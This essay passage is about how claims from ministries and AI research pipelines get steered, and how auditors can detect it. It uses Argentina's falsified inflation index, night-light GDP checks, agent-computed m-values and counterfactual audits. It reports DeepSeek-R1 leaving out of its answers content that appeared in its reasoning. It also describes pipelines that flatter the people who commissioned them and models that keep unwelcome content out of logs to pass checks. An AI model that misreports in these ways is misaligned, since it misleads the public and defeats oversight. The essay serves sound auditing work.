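In government, that protection comes partly from scientific integrity policies, which forbid officials to suppress or alter findings and give scientists somewhere to complain. Their record in the United States is discouraging. In September 2019 President Trump wrongly said that Hurricane Dorian threatened Alabama, and local forecasters contradicted him. The leaders of their agency, NOAA, then issued an unsigned statement criticising them. An outside panel found that NOAA's acting head, Neil Jacobs, had violated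 the agency's scientific integrity policy. Jacobs kept his job, and in October 2025 the Senate confirmed him as NOAA's permanent head.

The gold standard science order of May 2025 set aside the stronger protections of the Biden years by requiring agencies to return to the integrity policies of January 2021 until they had written new ones. Under its enforcement rules, a scientist who complains about pressure from one political appointee may have to complain to another. A 2012 act still protects federal employees who disclose censorship of research, if they reasonably believe it involves lawbreaking, gross mismanagement or a serious danger to the public. But this protection depends on enforcement, and in February 2025 Trump dismissed the head of the office that investigates such complaints.

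The most specific American law for AI companies is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026. It forbids developers of the most advanced models to retaliate against employees who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous reporting channel. The act also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a safety researcher could report a doctored risk assessment. But it protects only employees whose work is to assess or manage critical safety risks, and "catastrophic" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. It would not protect an economist whose employer had buried a study of job losses. It probably wouldn't protect METR's staff at Anthropic either, because they have Anthropic laptops but aren't its employees.

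The EU's Whistleblower Directive, which has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, is broader in one respect because it protects contractors as well as employees. US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced an AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 that would also cover contractors and stop companies from using contracts to make workers give up these rights. OpenAI used such contracts until May 2024, when *Vox* reported on the practice. It asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company or risk losing shares they had already earned.

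None of these laws prohibits merely asking a pipeline for a more welcome answer. An official or engineer who reveals such a request takes a considerable risk unless the request breaks some other rule or endangers the public.

### Who checks the checkers

All these safeguards rely on bodies that a principal might capture. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that it is not. METR's staff have close social ties to people at AI companies and work in a research centre that also hosts some of those people, and Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to decline the audit.

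*How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* explains that METR takes no payment for its assessments, though companies give it access and free use of their models. METR raised commitments of around $71 million from other sources in the six months to August 2026, according to its *Updates*, so Anthropic can't cut off its funding. But METR still depends on companies for access. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* acknowledges that METR's working relationships with companies shaped the process and that METR held back some unflattering claims. During the November assessment, Anthropic offered a job to a member of the team. Bot Mutiny reports that METR disclosed the offer, that the person declined it, and that a colleague without the conflict reviewed the work.

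Gyges is right about the ties but too quick to conclude that the assessments are worthless. Steering mostly makes welcome reports less reliable, as in the ministry example at the start. An assessor that wanted to please Anthropic would be very unlikely to volunteer that the company's risk report was inadequate, so readers can take METR's criticisms nearly at face value. METR's agreement that the risk is low needs confirmation from someone else.

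Two bodies that check the same research should have different funders and, ideally, staff from different social circles. The formula for the chance that two reviewers miss the same flaw also applies to capture. Suppose a principal has a 20% chance of capturing each of two bodies. If the two are independent, it has a 4% chance of capturing both. If they share donors and hire from the same small circle, so that the correlation r is 0.5, the chance is 12%. METR works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, which makes the companies easier to compare but gives their outside checks a shared weak point. There is some historical support for having rival funders. Soviet geneticists found shelter in physics institutes that Lysenko didn't control, and a publicly funded trial eventually counted deaths that drug companies had avoided counting.

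Rival assessors can also share an outlook without anyone capturing them. Three assessors who all worry about catastrophe may each neglect AI's effect on wages, and three economists may each neglect the risk of catastrophe. And a principal can set up its own rival, as the tobacco companies did with their research committee, so that the public hears opposite verdicts and believes neither. Asking rivals to say in advance which findings would change their minds helps, because a body that exists to defend a product will find it hard to name any.

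A government could let a research council, a trade union and an employers' federation each commission an evaluation of its training scheme, using models from different developers. To skew all the results, the ministry would have to influence three bodies that often disagree, although all three would still rely on the ministry's records.

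## How steering and its damage could be detected

How easily an investigator can detect steering depends on what she can access. Anyone can read the labour ministry's published claims. Fewer people can get the employment records behind them, and hardly anyone outside the ministry can run its pipeline. An investigator who has only the claims can still check some of them if she finds another measure of the same thing, one the ministry doesn't control.

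### Supermarket prices in Argentina

Argentina's inflation passed 12% in 2006, and subsidies and price controls failed to bring it down. In January 2007 the government took over the national statistics institute, INDEC, and dismissed the people responsible for the consumer price index. Official inflation stayed below 10% in 2007, but by the end of the year, expected inflation in surveys was 30%.

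Cavallo (2013), in *Online and official price indexes*, checked official inflation figures in five Latin American countries against prices on supermarket websites. From October 2007 to March 2011, software visited the sites every day and recorded the price of everything on sale. Cavallo combined these prices into an index for each country and compared it with the official index for the same kinds of goods. In Chile, online prices rose by an average of 3.00% a year and the official index by 3.19%. In Venezuela the figures were 27.43% and 29.38%, and the averages for Brazil and Colombia were also close. In Argentina, online prices rose by an average of 20.14% a year and the official index by 8.38%.

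The Argentine gap would be much weaker evidence without the other four countries, because online prices might rise faster than prices in shops. Cavallo also tested several innocent explanations. To check whether the supermarket was unusual, he looked at a second one, which sold only online and to richer customers, and it also showed inflation far above the official rate. The gap did not seem to come from INDEC recording government-controlled prices either. The prices of the 597 products that were under controls at some point rose about as fast as the rest, since shops raised prices quickly once each control ended. Finally, to check whether different methods caused the gap, Cavallo copied the basket of basic foods that the government used to measure extreme poverty. Its price rose by 91% online and 31% in the official figures.

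The two Argentine series rose and fell together, but the official one moved about a third as much. Cavallo suspects that somebody was shrinking the total at the end of the calculation, which takes far fewer people than falsifying thousands of individual prices. Two of the government's own price measures also diverged. Until 2006 the consumer price index had moved closely with the GDP deflator, which statisticians use to remove inflation from economic growth, but after 2007 the deflator rose considerably faster. If it had risen as slowly as the consumer price index, official growth would have been over 10% for several years, which nobody would have believed. A principal who falsifies one figure has to falsify every related figure to match, so contradictions between a ministry's reports are worth looking for.

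The false index distorted other statistics. Official figures put 9.9% of Argentines in poverty in early 2011, but online prices implied 25.9%. Using online prices also lowered the estimate of annual growth to March 2011 from the official 10% to about 0.5%, though Cavallo offers this only as a rough estimate. The government sent several economists letters that imposed large fines and threatened prison if they went on publishing their own inflation figures, but it couldn't stop software from collecting prices from a supermarket's website.

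### Economic growth seen from space

Governments also have reason to exaggerate economic growth. Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates*, compared reported growth with satellite measurements of light at night, which tends to increase as an economy grows and is very hard to fake. According to the Becker Friedman Institute's summary of the same title, the study covered 184 countries from 1992 to 2013.

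Martinez compared how much growth democracies and autocracies reported for the same increase in light. Suppose, with invented numbers, that when lights grow by 10%, democracies report average growth of 3% and autocracies report 4.05%. The autocracies' figure is 35% higher, which matches the exaggeration Martinez estimated. An autocracy that exaggerated by that much would report true growth of 2% as 2.7%. Official figures put five democracies among the twenty fastest-growing economies of the period. Martinez's corrected figures put ten there, according to the Harris School of Public Policy's *Luis Martinez Exposes Way Dictators Exaggerate Economic Performance*.

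The method assumes that, without manipulation, the relation between light and GDP wouldn't depend on how democratic a country is. This could be false if, for example, autocracies tended to have industries that produce little light. An earlier version of the study, *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates* (Martinez, 2017), found that differences in economic structure, urbanisation, electrification and statistical capacity couldn't explain the gap. It also found that the gap was larger in years of low growth and before elections, when governments have more reason to exaggerate. This is the most persuasive evidence, because a country's industries don't change just before an election.

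Clark, Pinkovskiy and Sala-i-Martin (2018), in *China's GDP Growth May be Understated*, also used satellite data on night lights. The data helped them decide how much weight to give various economic indicators for China, the largest autocracy, and their results were consistent with growth above the official rate. Both studies can be right, since Martinez estimated an average and some autocracies may report their growth accurately or even understate it. Night lights can therefore give readers reason to doubt autocracies' growth figures in general without showing which governments lied.

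For the training scheme, an independent measure might be a university's telephone survey of former participants. The survey could show that fewer of them had jobs than the ministry claimed. It would be weaker evidence of whether the scheme had got them those jobs, because establishing that also requires a fair comparison group. Many scientific claims have no independent measure to compare them with, so an investigator needs the data behind them to check them.

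### How unusual is the reported analysis?

An investigator with the employment records can rerun the ministry's analysis, but this only confirms the arithmetic. She needs to know what other reasonable analyses would have found. The m-value, which Miao and colleagues introduced alongside their persona experiments, measures how extreme the reported result is among them:

m = 2 min{P(T ≤ t), P(T ≥ t)}

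Here t is the reported result, T is the result of a defensible analysis drawn at random, and P is the share of such analyses. The formula doubles the smaller of two shares, the analyses with results at or below t and those with results at or above it, to allow for extreme results in either direction. The m-value describes how the result would vary across different analyses of the same data, whereas a p-value describes how it would vary if the same analysis were run on new data. A claim can therefore have a tiny p-value even if few other analysts would have reached it.

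Nobody has a list of all defensible analyses, so Miao and colleagues estimate the m-value with AI agents, a method they call Agentic Bootstrap:

1. An AI model reads the question and the description of the data and writes several researcher personas, some on each side of the dispute and one neutral.
2. Many agents analyse the data under each persona, and software records every specification they try, including those they would never have reported.
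3. A separate AI reviewer removes the specifications with serious errors.
4. The investigator counts how many of the remaining results are at least as extreme as the published one in the same direction, divides by the total, and doubles the answer.

Sixty agents produced about 6,000 specifications for testing whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state, of which 4,392 survived. The set cost about $100, and investigators can use it to check any number of claims about the same question and data. One human team had reported an estimate 12.2 standard errors below zero. That estimate's m-value was 0.03, which means that at most about 66 of the 4,392 specifications were as negative.

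Miao and colleagues calculated m-values for 897 analyses by 42 human teams. If the teams had picked their analyses at random from the agents' collection, 5% would have had an m-value below 0.05. Instead, 13.5% did, or about 121 analyses rather than the expected 45. The excess was smaller for m-values below 0.01, which made up 1.8% of the analyses compared with an expected 1%.

Statistically significant results stood out more. Of the human analyses with p below 0.05, 40% also had m below 0.05. Significant results are naturally more extreme than others, but the share was only 16.7% among the agents' significant results. Miao and colleagues take this as a sign of substantial selective reporting. They may well be right, but the teams may also have used methods that the agents didn't try, since about a fifth of the human analyses used a type of statistical model that no agent used. The teams also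 contributed about 21 analyses each on average, so a few unusual teams could account for much of the excess.

A sound analysis can have a low m-value. In the mid-1980s, a heart drug study that counted deaths would have looked extreme beside the many that counted heartbeats, even though it would have been the better study. An investigator should treat a low m-value as a reason to ask why the researchers chose their method, and accept a good answer.

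The agents themselves may also be biased. Suppose a fair collection of results follows a bell curve centred on zero, and the ministry reports a result two standard deviations above zero, which has an m-value of about 0.05. If the agents favour the ministry's view and shift the whole collection up by one standard deviation, the m-value of the same claim rises to 0.32, so the claim looks ordinary. This bias is a particular worry when the claim concerns an AI company, because some models are less critical of the companies that made them.

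Using opposed personas and several developers' models reduces the risk. When Miao and colleagues rebuilt the collection with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 instead of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, the two versions agreed on whether m was below 0.05 for 93% of the human analyses. But both models could share a blind spot. Such personas also have little effect on newer models, so those models' collections might be narrower and make ordinary human analyses look extreme. Someone also has to decide which analyses are defensible, and there is considerable room for disagreement. The AI reviewer agreed with the majority of human experts on 28 of 40 reports.

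### Testing the pipeline itself

An auditor with access to the pipeline can run experiments on it. In a counterfactual audit, she gives the pipeline the same records many times, telling it in half the runs that the minister hopes the scheme works and in the other half that he hopes it failed. This puts the comparison of two ministers with opposite hopes into practice. Researchers used the same idea when they changed the country in a request to see whether models refused more often.

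The audit needs many runs because a model's output varies from run to run. Suppose an honest pipeline reports success half the time on some ambiguous records. With 20 runs for each version, chance alone would produce a gap of 35 percentage points or more in about 4% of audits. With 400 runs for each version, a gap of 7 points or more would be about as rare. At the $1.68 a run that Miao and colleagues paid, the larger audit's 800 runs would cost around $1,300. The auditor should also include a version that changes something irrelevant, such as the minister's name, since almost any change of wording can slightly affect a model's output.

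In a planted-truth test, the auditor gives the pipeline data with a known right answer that the ministry won't like. The auditor could shuffle the labels in real employment records that show who took part in the scheme, much as Miao and colleagues shuffled their immigration figures. The records would still look real, but any effect of the scheme would be gone. The auditor could also make the scheme look harmful by deleting the jobs of some randomly chosen participants from the records.

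The auditor can also estimate the pipeline's likelihood ratio from enough runs on data with a real benefit and on shuffled data. Nobody can work out this ratio from a single report.

The two tests catch different faults:

| Pipeline | Does its verdict change with the minister's hopes? | Does it report success for a useless scheme? |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | No | Rarely |
| Told to please the minister | Yes | Often, if he hopes for success |
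| Trained to favour the scheme | No | Often |
| Always writes "mixed" | No | Never, nor for a scheme that works |
| Honest, but the ministry releases only welcome reports | No | Rarely |

The last pipeline passes both tests because the fault lies with the ministry. To find it, the auditor would need to know how many reports the ministry had commissioned. A ministry could also give the auditor an honest version of its pipeline and use another for real work. The auditor could reduce this risk by mixing planted datasets in with the ordinary jobs without announcing them.

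### Reasoning that doesn't reach the answer

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, so an auditor can check whether the answer leaves out something that appeared in the reasoning. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara ran this check on DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025). They took 646 topics from an archive of articles that Chinese authorities had censored and asked the model, in Chinese, to comment on each one. For comparison, they used 20 topics unrelated to China, such as the 2023 Nobel Prize in Physics.

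The model refused outright on 12 of the 646 topics, four times with an error message and eight times with a blank reply. In another 72 cases, about 11%, its reasoning mentioned keywords from the prompt but its answer contained none of them. Counting only refusals would have missed most of the suppression, which was most common for topics about the legal system, politics and history. None of the 22 topics about science and technology showed either problem, but these were news stories that the authorities had censored, and the model wasn't doing research on them.

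Neither problem occurred with the 20 comparison topics, but that sample is small. Even if answers on such topics also dropped every keyword 11% of the time, there would be about a 10% chance of seeing none in 20. A broader measure, the share of keywords that carried over from the reasoning to the answer, did differ significantly between the two groups. But counting keywords is crude, because an answer can discuss a topic in other words.

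Qiu and colleagues also tried to work out what the model would have said without suppression. They gave its reasoning to a related model, DeepSeek-V3, and treated the reply as the expected answer. The real answers to questions about specific events often lacked words such as "transparency" and "facts" that appeared in the expected ones. Some of the other missing words, such as "comment" and "objective", may have appeared in the expected answers only because DeepSeek-V3 received the reasoning without a question and started evaluating it.

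For a research pipeline, the equivalent check is to compare the execution log with the report. If the log contains an estimate that the scheme lowered women's employment and the report doesn't mention women, the auditor has a specific omission to investigate. The check can find only what the system wrote down. A model will pass if it treats the official account as true, because its log will contain nothing that the report omits. It will also pass if it has learned to keep unwelcome content out of its written reasoning.

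### False alarms

All these tests sometimes flag honest work. Suppose 50 of 1,000 published claims are steered, and a test catches 60% of them but also flags 5% of the honest claims. It will flag 30 steered claims and about 48 honest ones, so only about 39% of the flagged claims are steered. It will also miss 20 steered claims. In general, if s is the share of claims that are steered, d the share of those that the test detects, and f the false alarm rate, the share of flagged claims that are steered is

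sd / (sd + (1 − s)f)

The answer depends heavily on s, which nobody knows. If only 10 of the 1,000 claims were steered, the share of flagged claims that were steered would fall to 11%. A newspaper that named every flagged researcher would be wrong about roughly eight in nine.

A second test helps if its errors have different causes from the first test's. Suppose it has the same error rates and the auditor applies it only to the flagged claims. It would flag 18 of the 30 steered claims and two or three of the honest ones, so about 88% of the claims flagged by both tests would be steered. But 32 of the 50 steered claims would now go undetected. Computing the m-value with two similar models would help much less, because an honest but unusual method would probably look extreme both times.

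An auditor can be much surer that a principal is steering claims than that any one claim was steered. If a ministry publishes 40 claims and the test is expected to raise about two false alarms, the probability of it flagging ten by chance is around 1 in 50,000, provided the false alarms are independent. The auditor still couldn't tell which of the ten were steered. She could also check whether the flagged claims mostly favor the ministry, since honest mistakes should sometimes embarrass it.

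### Proving that somebody meant it

Even a clear pattern of bias doesn't show that anyone intended it. Argentina's courts have spent years on the question of intent. Guillermo Moreno was the official in charge of domestic trade when the government took over INDEC. MercoPress (2024) reported that a court had convicted him and Beatriz Paglieri, who had run the price index, and acquitted two rank-and-file employees. The charges against Moreno included abuse of authority, destroying records and seven counts of falsifying public documents.

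In May 2025 an appeals court upheld Moreno's conviction for abuse of authority and destroying records, but refused the prosecutors' request to convict him of falsification as well. According to La Voz's *La Justicia confirmó la condena contra Guillermo Moreno por manipular datos*, the courts found that he had pressed INDEC's officials to hand over confidential data and change how they calculated the index. Moreno said in a television interview that the courts had cleared him of manipulating data, according to La Nación's *Tenso cruce entre Guillermo Moreno y Romina Manguel*.

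The supermarket prices couldn't have settled this, because Cavallo's data begin nine months after the conduct in the ruling, which ran from about Easter 2006 to January 2007. They show that the official index was wrong, but not who made it wrong or on whose orders. The conviction may be overturned. *Mandan a un tribunal oral a revisar si corresponde anular la condena* (Cappiello, 2026) reports that in September 2026 a higher court told the trial court to consider whether the time limit for prosecution had run out. The case began with a complaint in February 2007, according to *Casación rechazó un recurso de la Fiscalía y un tribunal oral revisará* (Perfil, 2026).

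Proof of intent usually comes from documents or witnesses. In *AI will soon be able to audit all published research*, Kaurov and Oreskes describe a widely cited review of the safety of the weedkiller glyphosate. The review appeared independent until documents from lawsuits against Monsanto showed that the company's employees had ghostwritten it. Reanalysing the evidence could have exposed a slant but not who wrote the review. The review continued to influence citations, policy documents and Wikipedia pages after the exposure, so detecting steering doesn't by itself repair the damage.

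Readers can discount a report, and a ministry can replace a faulty pipeline, without proof of intent. A court needs that proof before punishing someone, and a journalist should have it before calling someone a liar. Automation could make intent easier to prove in some cases, because a written instruction to favour the scheme is much better evidence than a memory of a conversation. If a model picked up its preference by accident in training, there may be no culprit.

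### Questions that nobody asked

A suppressed question leaves the least evidence. Outsiders can compare a false inflation rate with shop prices or calculate an m-value for a selective analysis. But if the ministry never asks whether its scheme takes jobs from other workers, they have no claim to check, dataset to reanalyse or log to read. The false-alarm calculation also omits such cases, because it counts only published claims.

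Stopping work that has already begun is easier to notice. By the time Cavallo wrote, seven Argentine provinces had announced they would stop publishing their own inflation figures, and anyone following those figures could see them end. A question dropped early may survive in a rejected proposal or an unused draft. If a pipeline suggests its own research questions, its log could also record which ones officials turned down, and an auditor could check whether those were mostly the awkward ones.

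Without such records, an investigator can only compare what a country has studied with what similar countries have. If ten similar countries have studied whether their training schemes displace other workers and one never has, the gap is suspicious, but its ministry may have lacked money or data, or not thought of the question. And if every country's ministry avoids the question, the comparison won't reveal a gap.

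### Auditing the published literature

AI may soon make it possible to check the entire scientific literature. Kaurov and Oreskes argue that AI systems could do this if they had access to the full text of papers and enough computing power. They point out that software already scans millions of figures for duplication and manipulation, and looks for the garbled phrases typical of paper mills, businesses that sell fake or worthless papers. The volunteer-run Black Spatula Project is testing whether AI models can find mistakes in published mathematics.

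Miao and colleagues suggest going further and reanalysing the data behind published studies. A literature review normally combines the results that researchers chose to publish. Agents could produce the results of many other reasonable analyses, and readers could compare the two. If published studies of training schemes were consistently more favourable than the reanalyses, that would suggest selection of favourable results across the field, even if no single paper looked suspicious. Future AI models could also learn from the reanalyses, and so depend less on a literature that underreports failures. Reanalysing ten thousand questions at $100 each would cost about $1 million, a small sum for a research agency. Access to the data is a bigger obstacle, because researchers never share the data behind many papers.

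Kaurov and Oreskes expect an audit to find some outright fraud and many more ordinary errors. It would also show how much published research is inconsequential, which scientists already know but the public may not. They worry that people would take these findings as proof that science is broken, especially if they saw the AI as impartial, and that disinformation campaigns would exploit them. A government watchdog could run such an audit, but so could a corporation or a group hostile to science. Kaurov and Oreskes urge scientists to prepare for the findings or, preferably, to run the audit themselves.

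An audit with a 5% false alarm rate would wrongly flag 50,000 out of a million honest papers. A company that wanted to discredit research on its product could audit only the studies that found harm and publish a long list of flaws, many of them real. Readers could conclude very little from the list unless they knew how many flaws the same software found in the favourable studies. Anyone who runs an audit should therefore fix the rules in advance, apply them to every study on a question whatever its result, and have people check the flags before naming anybody.

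An AI system that audits the literature also does research on someone's behalf, so outsiders should test it as they would any other such system. They could plant the same errors in papers that suit its owner and in papers that don't, then compare how many it finds in each group.
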